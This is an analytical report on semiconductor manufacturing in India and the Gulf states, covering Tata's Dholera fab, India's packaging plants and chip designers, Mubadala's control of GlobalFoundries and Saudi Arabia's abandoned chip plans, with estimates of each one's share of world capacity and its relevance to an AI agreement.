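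Tata's engineers may well have planned all along to start with older nodes. PSMC's spokesman said that technology transfers usually begin that way, and Tata's February 2024 announcement listed five nodes from 28 to 110 nm without saying which would come first. But the public had been told otherwise. Tata's chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, had called 28 nm the starting point of the group's chip business in an annual report, as Outlook Business noted, and Huang, whose company is Tata's main partner, had told an interviewer much the same.

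The change matters a good deal to Tata's business. According to Indian Infrastructure's *Tata Electronics to launch India’s first chip fab on 90-nanometre technology* (2026), 90 nm serves lower-end industrial and car chips and could become obsolete in the coming years. A 28 nm process fits up to ten times as many transistors into the same area, and its customers include makers of phones and network equipment. The change hardly affects the supply of AI chips, because even 28 nm is five or six generations behind the processes used to make Nvidia's current processors.

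Even mid-2028 looks optimistic for first sales. In September Vaishnaw said he expected the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Processing and customers' tests take months, so the fab would have to start its first wafers in the opening weeks of 2028 to begin sales by mid-year. Sales are more likely to begin in late 2028 or 2029, which would put full output around 2030 or 2031.

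The town around the fab is also unfinished. IANS's *Gujarat emerges as hub for semiconductor projects as Dholera builds supporting township* (2026) summarises an official factsheet, according to which a fire station, a food court and a "Tent City" were complete in September. A hotel was still under construction, a 200-bed hospital was due in December, and the homes will not be ready until the second half of 2027. This schedule is compatible with a start in 2028 but leaves little slack, because the engineers who install and adjust the machines need housing before then.

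### What PSMC can and cannot hand over

Under its "Fab IP" business model, PSMC sells its knowledge of how to build and run a fab but neither invests in the fab nor operates it. According to Tata Electronics (2024), PSMC helps design and build the plant, licenses a set of processes, provides engineers to get them working and trains Tata's staff. PSMC expects more than NT$20 billion (about $620 million) in fees over three or four years, or roughly 6% of the project's cost.

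PSMC had planned a fab in Japan with the financial group SBI, but the project failed. The Japanese government wanted PSMC to guarantee that the subsidised plant would keep running for ten years, and Huang refused, partly because PSMC would not have owned a significant stake. He preferred the terms in India, where PSMC receives fees and Tata, which has never run a fab, is responsible for running the plant.

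Huang was also hesitant about the Indian project at first. By mid-2023 he was warning how hard it would be to start from nothing. He later said that Taiwan's then president, Tsai Ing-wen, had asked PSMC to go to India as a pioneer for other Taiwanese companies. Chen and Hsiao's sources thought PSMC probably wouldn't have gone without her request.

PSMC, the world's seventh-largest contract chipmaker in 2024, can transfer only the technology it has. The fab it opened in Taiwan in May 2024 was designed for 28 nm. Tata has announced access to "leading edge" nodes, but the most advanced node it lists is 28 nm. Below about 20 nm, chipmakers had to replace flat transistors with upright, fin-shaped ones because the flat ones leaked too much current. PSMC has never mass-produced fin-shaped transistors, so Tata would need another partner to make them.

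A fab like Dholera could plausibly make one part of an AI chip, the sheet of silicon wiring that joins processor and memory in advanced packaging. This sheet contains few or no transistors, and foundries can make it with processes of around 65 nm. Dholera's 55 and 90 nm lines would be in the right range. But Tata's published list of products doesn't include these sheets, and several established foundries could make them too. Another company would still have to mount the processor and memory on them, which is the harder job.

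### Machines, staff and suppliers

On 16 May 2026, Tata and ASML signed a memorandum of understanding with the Indian and Dutch prime ministers present. According to ASML (2026), the company will provide lithography tools (the machines that print the circuits) for Dholera, help the fab reach full production, train staff and cooperate on research. The announcement doesn't specify tool models, quantities, prices or delivery dates. Such a memorandum usually records the companies' intentions, and firm orders come separately.

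Dholera won't need extreme ultraviolet machines. Older deep ultraviolet ones can print 90 nm chips, but for 28 nm Tata will need immersion machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines. The Dutch government requires export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, so even India's 28 nm line may depend on a Dutch licence. India should have little trouble getting one while relations are as good as they were in May. But the Dutch government could become less willing later, and the fab will need spare parts and servicing for as long as it runs.

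Tata may find it harder to hire skilled staff than to buy machines. By February 2026 it had sent "a couple of hundred" staff to PSMC for training, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*, and a person familiar with the plans called talent the biggest gap. A fab of this size typically employs a few thousand people. Tata has hired executives from Intel and GlobalFoundries, which should help, but TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, estimates it takes at least eight years to educate and train a chip engineer. Dholera's first engineers will therefore have learned the job elsewhere or will work alongside Taiwanese colleagues.

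Tata Group's *Building India’s Semiconductor Backbone* (2026) lists supplier agreements with Tokyo Electron for equipment, with Merck for materials and gas systems, and with the American company Synopsys, which will help write the design kits that show customers what the fab can make. Four more agreements followed on 18 September 2026, with Japanese and Malaysian companies, according to Business Today's *Tata Electronics partners with Japanese, Malaysian firms to boost semiconductor manufacturing* (2026). One is with Kelington of Malaysia, which will help connect each machine to its power, gas and water (tool hook-up). Sumitomo Chemical will supply acids, solvents and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing. Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹7 billion in a materials plant nearby.

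These deals address Dholera's lack of nearby suppliers. A fab in Taiwan can get a missing chemical locally, while Dholera will at first import nearly everything. The deals don't make India less dependent on other countries, since most of the suppliers are foreign and several will ship from abroad.

Possible customers include Intel, Bosch and the Indian defence company Bharat Electronics. All three have agreed to collaborate with Tata on chips, but much of the wording is about exploring what they might do. The most concrete agreement is with Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips in large volumes. According to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026), Tata and Nexperia will prepare Dholera to make Nexperia's MOSFETs, basic electronic switches that don't need a modern node. None of these announcements gives an order volume.

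Chen and Hsiao doubted in 2024 that enough orders would come. India had few chip design companies big enough to fill a fab, and the world already had too much mature-node capacity. China has kept adding capacity since then, and a new fab with untested yields will have to compete with Chinese fabs on price.

### How much of the world's capacity this is

The industry association SEMI counts capacity in 200 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so Dholera's 50,000 wafers per month equal 112,500 in SEMI's units. The table compares that figure with SEMI's forecasts for 2025 and with PSMC's capacity in 2024.

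| Compared with | Capacity per month (200 mm wafers) | Dholera at full output |
|---|---|---|
| The world, all nodes | 33.6 million | 0.3% |
| The world, 50 nm and older | about 14 million | 0.8% |
| PSMC | about 394,000 | 29% |
| The world, 7 nm and newer | about 2.2 million | none |

The 0.8% figure is a high estimate because it assumes that the fab makes nothing newer than 50 nm. If 28 nm and nearby nodes are included, the fab's share of mature capacity falls to about 0.4%. All of these shares will be smaller by the time the fab reaches full capacity, because other companies are still adding capacity.

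If Dholera closed, its rivals would have to expand their capacity by 0.8% to replace it. That is roughly two months of growth at the annual rate of about 5% that SEMI expected in 2025 for capacity at 50 nm and older. Some customers could suffer for longer, because a carmaker that had approved a part from Dholera might need a year to approve another. In late 2025, a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments over Nexperia interrupted supplies of the company's simple chips, and some carmakers cut production within weeks. A similar shortage would give India some leverage over carmakers but very little over Nvidia.

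The fab's income will be modest as well. At $2,000 a wafer, a reasonable guess for a mix of mature nodes, 600,000 wafers a year would bring in $1.2 billion. The $11 billion cost, spread over ten years, comes to $1.1 billion a year, which leaves almost nothing for wages, chemicals and power. Because the two governments are paying about half of the investment, Tata has a chance of making money. An Indian company building a second fab would probably ask for a similar subsidy.

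### The road to smaller nodes

In January 2026 Vaishnaw spoke of reaching 7 nm by 2030 and 3 nm by 2032. He has also described the government's programme as a 20-year roadmap. These are the steps between Dholera's first wafers and those targets.

| Node | Printing machines | Companies with a working process | Likely customers | Commitments announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 55 nm | Deep ultraviolet | PSMC and many others | Makers of power, display and car chips | Licence, subsidy, construction |
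| 28 nm | Immersion | PSMC and several others | Makers of phone, network and car chips | Licence and subsidy, but no start date |
| 22 nm | Immersion | Several foundries | Much the same | A remark by Huang in 2024 |
| 14–16 nm | Immersion, with repeated exposures | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC | Makers of network and car processors | None |
| 7 nm | Many repeated exposures, or extreme ultraviolet | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Makers of phone and older AI processors | None |
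| 3 nm | Extreme ultraviolet | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Makers of new phone and AI processors | None |

So the roadmap has firm backing only down to 28 nm. Inc42's *Tata’s Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India’s First Chip* reported a remark about 22 nm, which would be a small step because it refines 28 nm and needs no new kind of transistor. The step to 14 nm is much larger, and the companies in the fourth row have little reason to train a competitor unless somebody pays them a great deal.

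India has some of the money that a leading-edge fab would need. In July 2026 the Indian cabinet approved new incentives worth ₹1.28 trillion, about 1.4 times the full cost of Dholera, but they also have to cover chip design, equipment and supply chains. In its second phase, the India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that runs the programme, offers a new fab 40% of its eligible cost, down from 50% in the first phase. For a $20 billion leading-edge fab, that would be up to $8 billion, more than half of the new package. Gujarat or another state might add to that, but a company would still have to risk several billion dollars of its own.

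The same rules require an applicant to own or license a production-ready process. That could rule out the quickest route, which is to license IBM's 2 nm process. IBM licensed it to Japan's Rapidus and might do the same for an Indian company, but IBM runs no large fabs itself, so nobody will know whether the process is ready until Rapidus makes good chips in volume.

Vaishnaw's dates don't look achievable. China's SMIC took seven years to get from 28 nm to a 7 nm-class process, and it had already been running fabs for well over a decade. To reach 7 nm by 2030, India would have about two years from Dholera's first sales, and it has no partner chosen or site under construction for that process. His 20-year roadmap is closer to what Taiwan and China managed. It would end in the early 2040s, counting from the launch of the subsidy programme in late 2021.

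A foreign company could shorten this by building a leading-edge fab of its own in India, as TSMC did in Arizona. None has said it will, and Huang has said the large Taiwanese chipmakers are unlikely to come.

### The best case for India

India could still succeed despite Dholera's late and modest start. Tata expects Indian demand for chips to pass $110 billion a year by 2030, about ninety times what the fab might earn. Much of that demand is for phone processors and memory that Dholera can't make, but the rest is more than enough for a fab this size.

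Tata is also unusually well suited to owning a business that may lose money for years, because its companies had combined revenue of $165 billion in 2023–24 and charitable trusts own two thirds of the holding company. Samsung's other businesses similarly supported it through its early losses in memory chips. Tata could also provide some of the demand for the fab's chips, because it makes cars, telecoms equipment and iPhones.

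India has many engineers who know the industry, including some who have spent their careers at American chip companies and might return. It has spent heavily, and its government approved a second round of incentives before Dholera had produced a wafer under the first. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all want to sell India what it needs, whereas China has had to build much of its industry while they cut off its access to the best machines.

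If all this succeeds, Tata could add 28 nm in 2029 or 2030, fill the fab soon afterwards, and start a second fab before the first is full. A foreign partner could license it a 14 nm process that reaches production around 2035. Even then, India would be making no leading-edge AI processors. But it would be roughly where SMIC was in 2019, only three years before SMIC's 7 nm-class process, so the parties to an AI agreement still in force in 2035 would have good reason to put inspectors in an Indian 14 nm fab.

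## What do India's packaging plants and chip designers add?

The Dholera fab is still under construction, but five smaller Indian chip plants have begun commercial production. The government classes all five as assembly and test plants, which turn finished wafers into packaged chips. India also has roughly a fifth of the world's chip designers. Some of them work on leading-edge processors, mostly for foreign companies.

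### The India Semiconductor Mission

The government set up the mission in December 2021 with a budget of ₹760 billion (about $8 billion). From 2022 it offered to cover 50% of packaging plants' eligible costs, the same share as for fabs. According to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, the first phase has 12 approved projects with planned investment of more than ₹1.64 trillion (about $17 billion). Dholera accounts for over half of that. Two others are fabs for silicon carbide power chips and gallium nitride displays, and the remaining nine are packaging plants. The government lists appliances, cars, telecoms and aerospace among the industries it expects the projects to supply, but not data centres.

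The second phase's ₹1.28 trillion must cover fabs, packaging, chip design, equipment, research and training, and each plant gets a smaller share of its cost than before. Advanced packaging plants can now get up to 35% of their cost and conventional ones up to 25%, as Business Today's *India's ISM 2.0 cuts chip subsidies, bets on building a deeper ecosystem* (2026) explains. Under the rules in India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Assembly, Testing, Marking and Packaging (ATMP)*, applicants must invest at least ₹10 billion (about $100 million) and, like fab applicants, have a production-ready process.

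The rules define advanced packaging to include the 2.5D and 3D methods that join AI processors to their memory, but also wafer-level chip-scale packaging, which phone makers have long used for small, cheap chips. A company could therefore collect the higher subsidy without doing any work that an AI chip needs.

### The nine packaging plants

The simplest packages connect a chip to metal leads with thin wires (wire bonding). In flip-chip packaging, the chip lies face down on solder bumps, which leaves room for many more connections. AI chips need flip-chip joints and much finer silicon wiring between the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

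The table shows the planned output that companies or the government have announced, converted to a daily rate. Actual output and order volumes are mostly not public.

| Plant | Owner | Products | Planned output per day | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Sanand | Micron (US) | Ordinary memory chips, modules and drives | Not published | Producing since February 2026 |
| Kaynes, Sanand | Kaynes Technology (India) | Power modules and simple chips | 6 million | Producing since March 2026 |
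| CG Semi, Sanand | CG Power (India), with Renesas (Japan) and Stars (Thailand) | Car, industrial and consumer chips | 15 million | Producing since July 2026 |
| CDIL, Mohali | CDIL (India) | Power transistors and diodes | 0.4 million | Producing since September 2026 |
| Suchi, Surat | Suchi Semicon (India) | Simple power and analogue parts | 2.8 million | Producing since September 2026 |
| Tata, Jagiroad | Tata Electronics (India) | Wire-bonded and flip-chip packages | 48 million | Pilot production |
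| HCL-Foxconn, Jewar | HCL (India) and Foxconn (Taiwan) | Display drivers | 1.2 million | Broke ground in February 2026 |
| 3D Glass Solutions, Bhubaneswar | 3D Glass Solutions (US) | Glass substrates and stacked modules | 0.14 million | Broke ground in April 2026 |
| ASIP, Andhra Pradesh | ASIP (India), with APACT (South Korea) | Phone, set-top box and car chips | 0.3 million | Signed its subsidy contract in October 2026 |

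India had five plants in production once Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the last two on 17 September (Kumar, 2026, *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*).

Of those five, Micron's plant in Sanand is the most closely connected to the AI industry. Micron is paying at most $825 million of its $2.75 billion cost, and the central and Gujarat governments are paying the rest. The plant receives memory wafers from Micron's fabs abroad, cuts them into chips and packages them, and Micron sells them to its usual customers. AI servers use ordinary memory as well as HBM, so some of the plant's output may end up in them. But Micron stacks its HBM elsewhere and has chosen Singapore for a large new HBM packaging plant.

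CG Semi offers a wider range of packages, from cheap ones with metal leads to flip-chip ones. Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, owns a small stake in CG Semi and is an obvious customer. Kaynes's first announced customer was Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, an American company that buys modules for controlling motors. HCL and Foxconn have named no buyers for their display drivers, though Foxconn assembles many devices with screens.

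Tata's plant at Jagiroad, in the north-eastern state of Assam, is by far the largest and will cost about ₹271 billion, according to KNN India. In June, Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, promised exports of 48 million chips a day from November (IANS, *Assam to Export 48 Million Chips Daily from November*, 2026). By early October, Tata had finished only the first clean room and begun pilot production, and Sarma expected the inauguration in December or January (The Sentinel, *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December*, 2026). A new plant normally takes a year or more to go from pilot to full production, so 48 million chips a day is unlikely before 2028.

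Nexperia is a likely customer for Jagiroad. Its agreement with Tata covers assembly and test as well as wafers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia partners with Tata Electronics on semiconductor manufacturing in India* (2026). Tata has also signed an agreement with Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that place and bond chips precisely, to help prepare the plant and move towards newer kinds of packaging. Agreements like these are easy to announce, and Hsiao (2026), in *Tata Electronics put 16 MoUs on the record at Semicon India*, found only five of the 16 memoranda in Tata's own announcements.

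Only one of the nine plants, in Bhubaneswar on India's east coast, is meant to do the kind of packaging AI chips use. 3D Glass Solutions wants to make glass sheets there that carry the wiring between chips, and to stack chips on them. The plan includes 13,200 of the most complex modules a year, and the company is also targeting defence and radio equipment. Even if every module went into an AI server, they would add very little to the millions of AI chips that Nvidia and its rivals sell each year.

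### Why 48 million chips a day is a small number

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. At its planned rate, Jagiroad would package that many chips in about ten hours, but its chips have too little in common with AI chips for the comparison to mean much. A plant can wire-bond a simple chip in seconds for a few cents, and dozens of companies across Asia do this work.

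An AI processor and its HBM need tens of thousands of tiny joints, and one bad joint can ruin a package containing thousands of dollars' worth of parts. Customers therefore pay far more for this work than for simple packaging, and trust very few companies with it. If a simple package earned 5 cents and an AI package $500, packaging 48 million simple chips would earn $2.4 million, the same as packaging 4,800 AI processors.

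A count of chips also doesn't show where the wafers come from. If all of Jagiroad's chips were 0.1 square centimetres, the size of a washing-machine controller, the plant would need about 210,000 wafers a month, more than four times Dholera's full output. Many of the chips will probably be smaller, but the plant will still depend on foreign fabs for years because it is opening well before Dholera.

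### Could the rest of the world do without Indian packaging?

At full output, the eight plants with published targets would package about 74 million parts a day, or 27 billion a year. The world ships more than a trillion chips and simpler semiconductor parts annually, so India's share would be less than 3%. Rivals could replace India's entire output by increasing their own by about 3%, possibly with machines they already have.

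Ordinary packaging plants are also quick to build. Vaishnaw said in August that one Indian plant had gone from groundbreaking to commercial production in 13 months, according to News On AIR (2026). This suggests that another country could replace such a plant about as quickly. Losing India's plants would affect the supply of AI chips even less, because none of the five now in production joins processors to HBM, as AI chip packaging requires.

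The Indian government wants to change this. *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the government's main think tank, recommends that India stop trying to catch up with the leaders in wafer production and focus on steps that could become chokepoints. By 2035, it calls for India to be among the top three countries for contract packaging and to have expertise in CoWoS and in joining HBM to processors. This is a sensible target because AI packaging is scarce and doesn't require a leading-edge fab. But the roadmap says India is short of people skilled in advanced packaging.

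A committed plant for packaging AI processors with HBM would change the result, if it were large enough. When rivals can expand by a fraction *f*, losing a supplier leaves a gap only if its share *s* satisfies

*s* > *f*/(1 + *f*).

With *f* = 10%, the supplier needs more than 9% of the world's capacity. Investors estimate that capacity at 170,000 to 200,000 wafers a month in 2026, so an Indian plant would need to handle at least 15,000 to 18,000, and more in later years as other companies expand. While the present shortage lasts, customers would notice the loss of even 5,000 wafers a month.

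No company has publicly committed to such a plant. The most promising lead is Tata and Intel's December 2025 agreement to explore advanced packaging in India, since Intel has its own alternative to CoWoS. Micron could also package HBM at Sanand. If it did a third of its HBM packaging there, India would handle 6% of the world's supply. Judging by the dates of similar plants elsewhere, either project would probably open in 2029 or later. Intel or Micron would still own the process and choose the customers.

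### Where the "fifth of the world's designers" comes from

Nearly every account of India's chip industry claims that a fifth of the world's chip designers are Indian. NITI Aayog gives 20% and credits the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The ministry's *Semiconductor R&D* (2024), an answer to a question in parliament, gives 19% and credits an American industry study, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024). The answer also cites a count of about 125,000 design engineers in India in 2022.

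But the claim is older than that study. Singal (2022) had already written in *Is India a 'semiconductor design' nation?* that India had up to 20% of the world's chip designers, more than 100,000 people. That earlier percentage does not seem to be based on any published count of designers worldwide.

The numbers also don't fit together well. If 125,000 engineers are 19% of the total, the world has about 660,000. But *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022) reported that most of the world's chip designers worked in the United States, where the whole chip industry employed little more than a quarter of a million people. The world total would then be roughly half a million at most, and India's share a quarter or more. The studies probably differ on who counts as a designer, for instance whether to include people who test designs or write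 low-level software. A fifth is a reasonable rough figure for India's share, which is certainly large.

### Who owns the designs

Texas Instruments opened a design centre in Bengaluru in the 1980s, and other foreign companies followed. According to Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, these centres made the city a hub for chip design, but India produced few chip companies of its own. Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom have large teams in the country. Tech Observer's *India now hosts 7% of global semiconductor design centres, says govt* quotes a minister as saying Indian engineers are working on 2 nm designs.

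The companies that employ India's chip designers own the results of their work. Ajai Chowdhry, a co-founder of the Indian computer company HCL, said in Outlook Business' *20% of global chip design happens in India* that most of this capacity serves global companies. Teams in the United States usually decide what a chip should do and how its main parts fit together, and Indian teams do much of the detailed work, according to a Bastion Research report described in The Tribune's *Around 20% of world's chip design engineers based in India*. When Palma and colleagues divided the whole industry's design revenue by the location of company headquarters, American companies earned 46%, and India's share was too small to have its own entry.

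To build up Indian ownership, the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission funds commercial designs only from companies that have Indian owners and keep the designs in India. A start-up can get up to ₹150 million (about $1.6 million) in seed money, and the government may later invest alongside venture capitalists. The seed money is enough to begin work on a chip for an electricity meter, but a leading-edge AI processor costs hundreds of millions of dollars to design.

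Results so far are modest. The Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026) reports that 75 institutions had sent 211 designs for manufacture by April 2026 and that fabs had successfully made seven chips, including some at 12 nm. Training on this scale should produce many more engineers, though most will probably join the foreign companies that pay best.

### Could the world replace India's designers?

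India's chip designers would be much harder to replace than its packaging plants. If India has 20% of the world's designers, employers elsewhere would need 25% more designers to make up for losing them all. If they could add only 10%, then 12% of the world's design work would go undone. Losing Micron's HBM would leave a slightly smaller gap under the same assumption.

Replacing India's chip designers would also take longer than building an ordinary packaging plant. Training a good designer takes about as long as building a fab and bringing it to full output, or longer. Palma and colleagues expected the United States alone to be short of 23,000 designers by 2030, and India has more than five times that many designers. They also say that hundreds of specialists may work for years on a single chip, and that engineers who can design one kind often can't design another.

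Closing a fab stops its output within weeks, but closing every design centre in India would affect AI developers more slowly. TSMC could keep making Nvidia's current processors because it already has the finished designs. The damage would come a year or two later, when new generations of processors arrived late. That delay might not harm an agreement to limit AI at all.

Companies could also shorten the delay in ways that don't work for a fab. They could move engineers from phone chips to AI processors, at least where the skills are similar, and move some of their Indian staff abroad. Design software that uses AI already does routine tasks, and further progress would reduce the number of people needed, possibly well before a new class of engineers graduated.

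India also has little control over this work. To use its designers as leverage, the government would have to forbid well-paid engineers from doing their jobs, and many would leave. It could not keep the designs from their owners, who hold copies abroad. The designers also need American software, which Washington can cut off, as it briefly did to Chinese customers in 2025. If India stayed outside an AI agreement, its engineers could help another non-member design better AI chips, but that country would still need a leading-edge fab to make them.

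India would have more influence if an Indian company owned a processor design that AI developers elsewhere could not easily replace. The government could then apply its own export rules to the design, as the United States does with Nvidia's. Such a company would need far more money than the mission offers, several generations of successful chips, and software good enough for developers to leave Nvidia. It would probably also need TSMC to make the chips for at least the next decade.

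## Do the Gulf states control anything that chipmaking needs?

The Gulf states have money for fabs but few chip engineers, the reverse of India's position. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund owns most of a large contract chipmaker. Both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have looked for companies to build fabs at home, but no Gulf state has a commercial fab. The region's most direct contribution to chipmaking is helium. Qatar provided about a third of the world's supply until the US-Israeli war with Iran cut off most of its exports in March 2026.

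### How Abu Dhabi came to own GlobalFoundries

The American processor company AMD made its own chips until 2009, when it sold its factories to a subsidiary of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund, because new fabs had become too expensive. According to GlobalFoundries' *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, the purchase covered AMD's plant in Dresden, Germany, and the site of a planned fab in Malta, New York. Abu Dhabi then bought Chartered Semiconductor, which had fabs in Singapore. In 2015 IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its loss-making chip plants, including one in Burlington, Vermont.

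GlobalFoundries still makes its chips in Malta, Burlington, Dresden and Singapore. It can process about 2.8 million wafers a year, more than four times the planned output of India's Dholera fab.

For nearly a decade, GlobalFoundries tried to keep up with TSMC and Samsung. It licensed Samsung's 14 nm process in 2014 and had a 7 nm process close to production when it gave up in 2018. Equipping a fab to make 7 nm chips in volume would have cost billions of dollars, and GlobalFoundries had few customers to spread that cost across. AMD, long its most important customer, had already turned to TSMC for its first 7 nm processors. Each node costs more than the last, so a foundry with small orders finds each one harder to pay for. In 2025 GlobalFoundries spent $722 million on plant, equipment and technology, a rate at which it would take about 28 years to pay for one leading-edge fab.

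The company now specialises in chips that don't need the newest nodes. Phones bring in 39% of its revenue, cars 21%, and communications and data centres together 11%. Its product closest to AI is silicon photonics, chips that turn electrical signals into light so data can travel quickly between servers. Demand for these chips is growing with AI data centres, but other foundries make them too.

Mubadala has been a patient owner of GlobalFoundries, which had an accumulated deficit of $13.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to the half-year accounts in its *Form 6-K* (2026). Then investors' enthusiasm for AI pushed up the price of chip shares, and Mubadala began to sell. Its stake fell from 81% at the end of 2025 to 77% after a sale in March 2026, according to its *Schedule 13G*. In late May it sold another 22 million shares for almost $1.9 billion, which left it with 73%, according to EnterpriseAM's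 *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. A notice from the fund's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026), puts the proceeds at about $1.8 billion. A Mubadala executive said the fund remained "highly committed" to the company's direction. At the May price, its remaining shares were worth about $35 billion.

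### What a majority owner can decide

Mubadala has extensive formal power over GlobalFoundries. It can nominate a majority of the directors, though it has so far named only five of the 13. Until its stake falls below 30%, the company needs Mubadala's consent to merge, borrow more than $200 million, change its business materially, or hire or fire a chief executive. The current chief executive, Tim Breen, came to the company on loan from Mubadala.

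Mubadala could even vote to close GlobalFoundries. The company is registered in the Cayman Islands, where shareholders can wind up a company with two thirds of the votes cast, and Mubadala has 73%. But closing it would endanger an investment worth tens of billions of dollars, and someone else could still buy the fabs in New York, Vermont, Dresden and Singapore.

Mubadala can't freely choose which country gets the company, because the buyer would need government approval. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of US agencies, screens foreign purchases of American businesses and can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal. Germany also screens foreign purchases.

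Abu Dhabi has even less say over where GlobalFoundries' chips and know-how go. American export controls cover much of the company's technology and restrict what some of its own employees may see. Moving a process between sites can require government approval, so copying the Malta fab in Abu Dhabi might need a US licence. The company takes these rules seriously because even small mistakes can be costly. It reports that past accidental breaches put it in default on some of its loans, although the lenders waived the defaults.

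GlobalFoundries also does defence work for the US government, under agreements that limit foreign influence over the company. If it broke these agreements, it could lose its security clearance and the contracts that require one. It has also accepted an award of up to $1.575 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip plants in the United States. The terms restrict changes of control, expansion in certain countries and the licensing of technology there.

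The US government is also becoming a shareholder in GlobalFoundries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department planned to grant the company $375 million for a foundry to make quantum-computing chips, in return for a stake of about 1% (SiliconANGLE, *US issues $2B+ in grants to IBM, others for quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). NIST (2026), an agency of the department, described such stakes as non-controlling. The department finalized the award in September (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). In July it had also promised $300 million for silicon photonics, again with a 1% stake (SiliconANGLE, *GlobalFoundries to receive $300M in federal funding for silicon photonics research*, 2026). It is unclear whether the two stakes add up to 2%, but either way they bring few votes, and Washington already has more influence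 through export controls and the terms of its grants.

GlobalFoundries has about 3% of the world's contract chipmaking, so if Mubadala did somehow stop its production, rivals would need to grow by only about the same percentage to replace the lost capacity. Replacing the chips themselves would take longer. GlobalFoundries estimates that 63% of the wafers it ships carry products that nobody else could make without a significant redesign. Makers of phones and cars would be short of chips for a year or two, but makers of AI processors would lose very little.

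### The Abu Dhabi fabs that never came

Mubadala once intended to make chips at home. Its chief operating officer, Waleed Al Muhairi, promised that "in four years, you'll see the first foundry in Abu Dhabi", according to MEED, a Middle Eastern business magazine. The fund had committed $10 billion to the project through GlobalFoundries. AMD still owned part of GlobalFoundries at the time and gave up its last shares in 2012, so the foundry should have opened by 2016. Mubadala never built it. The Gulf lacked the infrastructure for a plant that costs so much and goes out of date so fast, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MEED's *TSMC and Samsung in early UAE talks* (2024).

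The same September 2024 report described a far bigger plan. TSMC executives had visited the UAE to discuss a complex of several fabs that could match the company's most advanced plants in Taiwan. Samsung had sent people too. The projects could cost more than $100 billion. The UAE would pay, with Mubadala in a central role. The aim was to raise world chip output and lower prices without hurting the chipmakers' profits.

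Washington worried that advanced chips could reach China from the UAE. The Decoder's *TSMC and Samsung consider building $100B chip factories in UAE* describes a proposal to address this by letting the United States oversee production and shipments. Under this arrangement, the UAE would have paid for the fabs and the United States would have had a say in who received the chips.

TSMC said at the time that it was focused on its projects in the United States, Japan and Germany and had no new plans to announce. Mubadala also said it had nothing concrete to announce. Two years later, neither chipmaker has announced a plant in the UAE.

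MGX, an Abu Dhabi company set up to invest in AI, was also reportedly discussing chips with OpenAI in 2024. Its largest announced commitment that year was to a partnership with Microsoft and the investment firm BlackRock that aimed to raise up to $100 billion for data centres and the power to run them. Through that partnership, MGX would own and host AI chips rather than make them.

The UAE's only firm chip project is much smaller. On 7 May 2026 Tawazun, a government body that develops the country's defence industry, signed an agreement with the American arms company Lockheed Martin to design and assemble chiplets, small chips that work together in one package (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Halcon, part of the Emirati defence group EDGE, will put them in targeting and guidance systems, and Khalifa University will train engineers. The announcement gives no cost, capacity or opening date, and doesn't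 mention making wafers. Assembling chiplets teaches some of the skills used to package AI processors, but a plant that supplies guided weapons only has to make thousands of packages a year, perhaps tens of thousands, while the AI industry needs millions.

### Saudi Arabia tries and stops

Saudi Arabia started later and with more money. In February 2024 its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Alat, a company with $100 billion to bring electronics manufacturing to the kingdom. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired it, and Amit Midha, formerly of the computer maker Dell, ran it. Midha said Alat would invest in chips that year and was already talking to possible partners.

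Alat's head of semiconductors, Ross Jatou, told Bloomberg that the company planned to produce one million wafers by 2030 and that these would help bring in about $10 billion, Gulf News reported. If he meant one million a year, that is about 83,000 wafers a month, well above Dholera's 50,000. The plan also implied revenue of up to $10,000 a wafer, about five times a reasonable price for mature nodes, so Alat must have hoped to use a much more advanced process or to earn income from finished products too.

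In June 2024 the government added a more modest scheme, the National Semiconductor Hub, to attract 50 chip design companies by 2030. They would design simple chips and have them made abroad, at least in the medium term. "We're not trying to replace Nvidia or challenge Intel," said the hub's head, Naveed Sherwani. The hub offered companies access to a 1 billion riyal ($267 million) fund and would pay half the salaries of Saudi staff for two years. Three companies had signed up at the launch and ten more had applied.

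Alat's chip plans ended within about two years, before the war. In April 2026 the news site Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Public Investment Fund had dismissed Midha and that Alat had given up on chip production, reassigned its semiconductor team and shifted the money towards data centres (Martin 2026, *Saudi's $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions*). Alat had tried several times to invest in chipmakers and to agree on plants in the kingdom, but each attempt failed because governments in Asia, Europe and the United States were competing for the same companies. Lower oil prices had meanwhile led the kingdom to review its spending.

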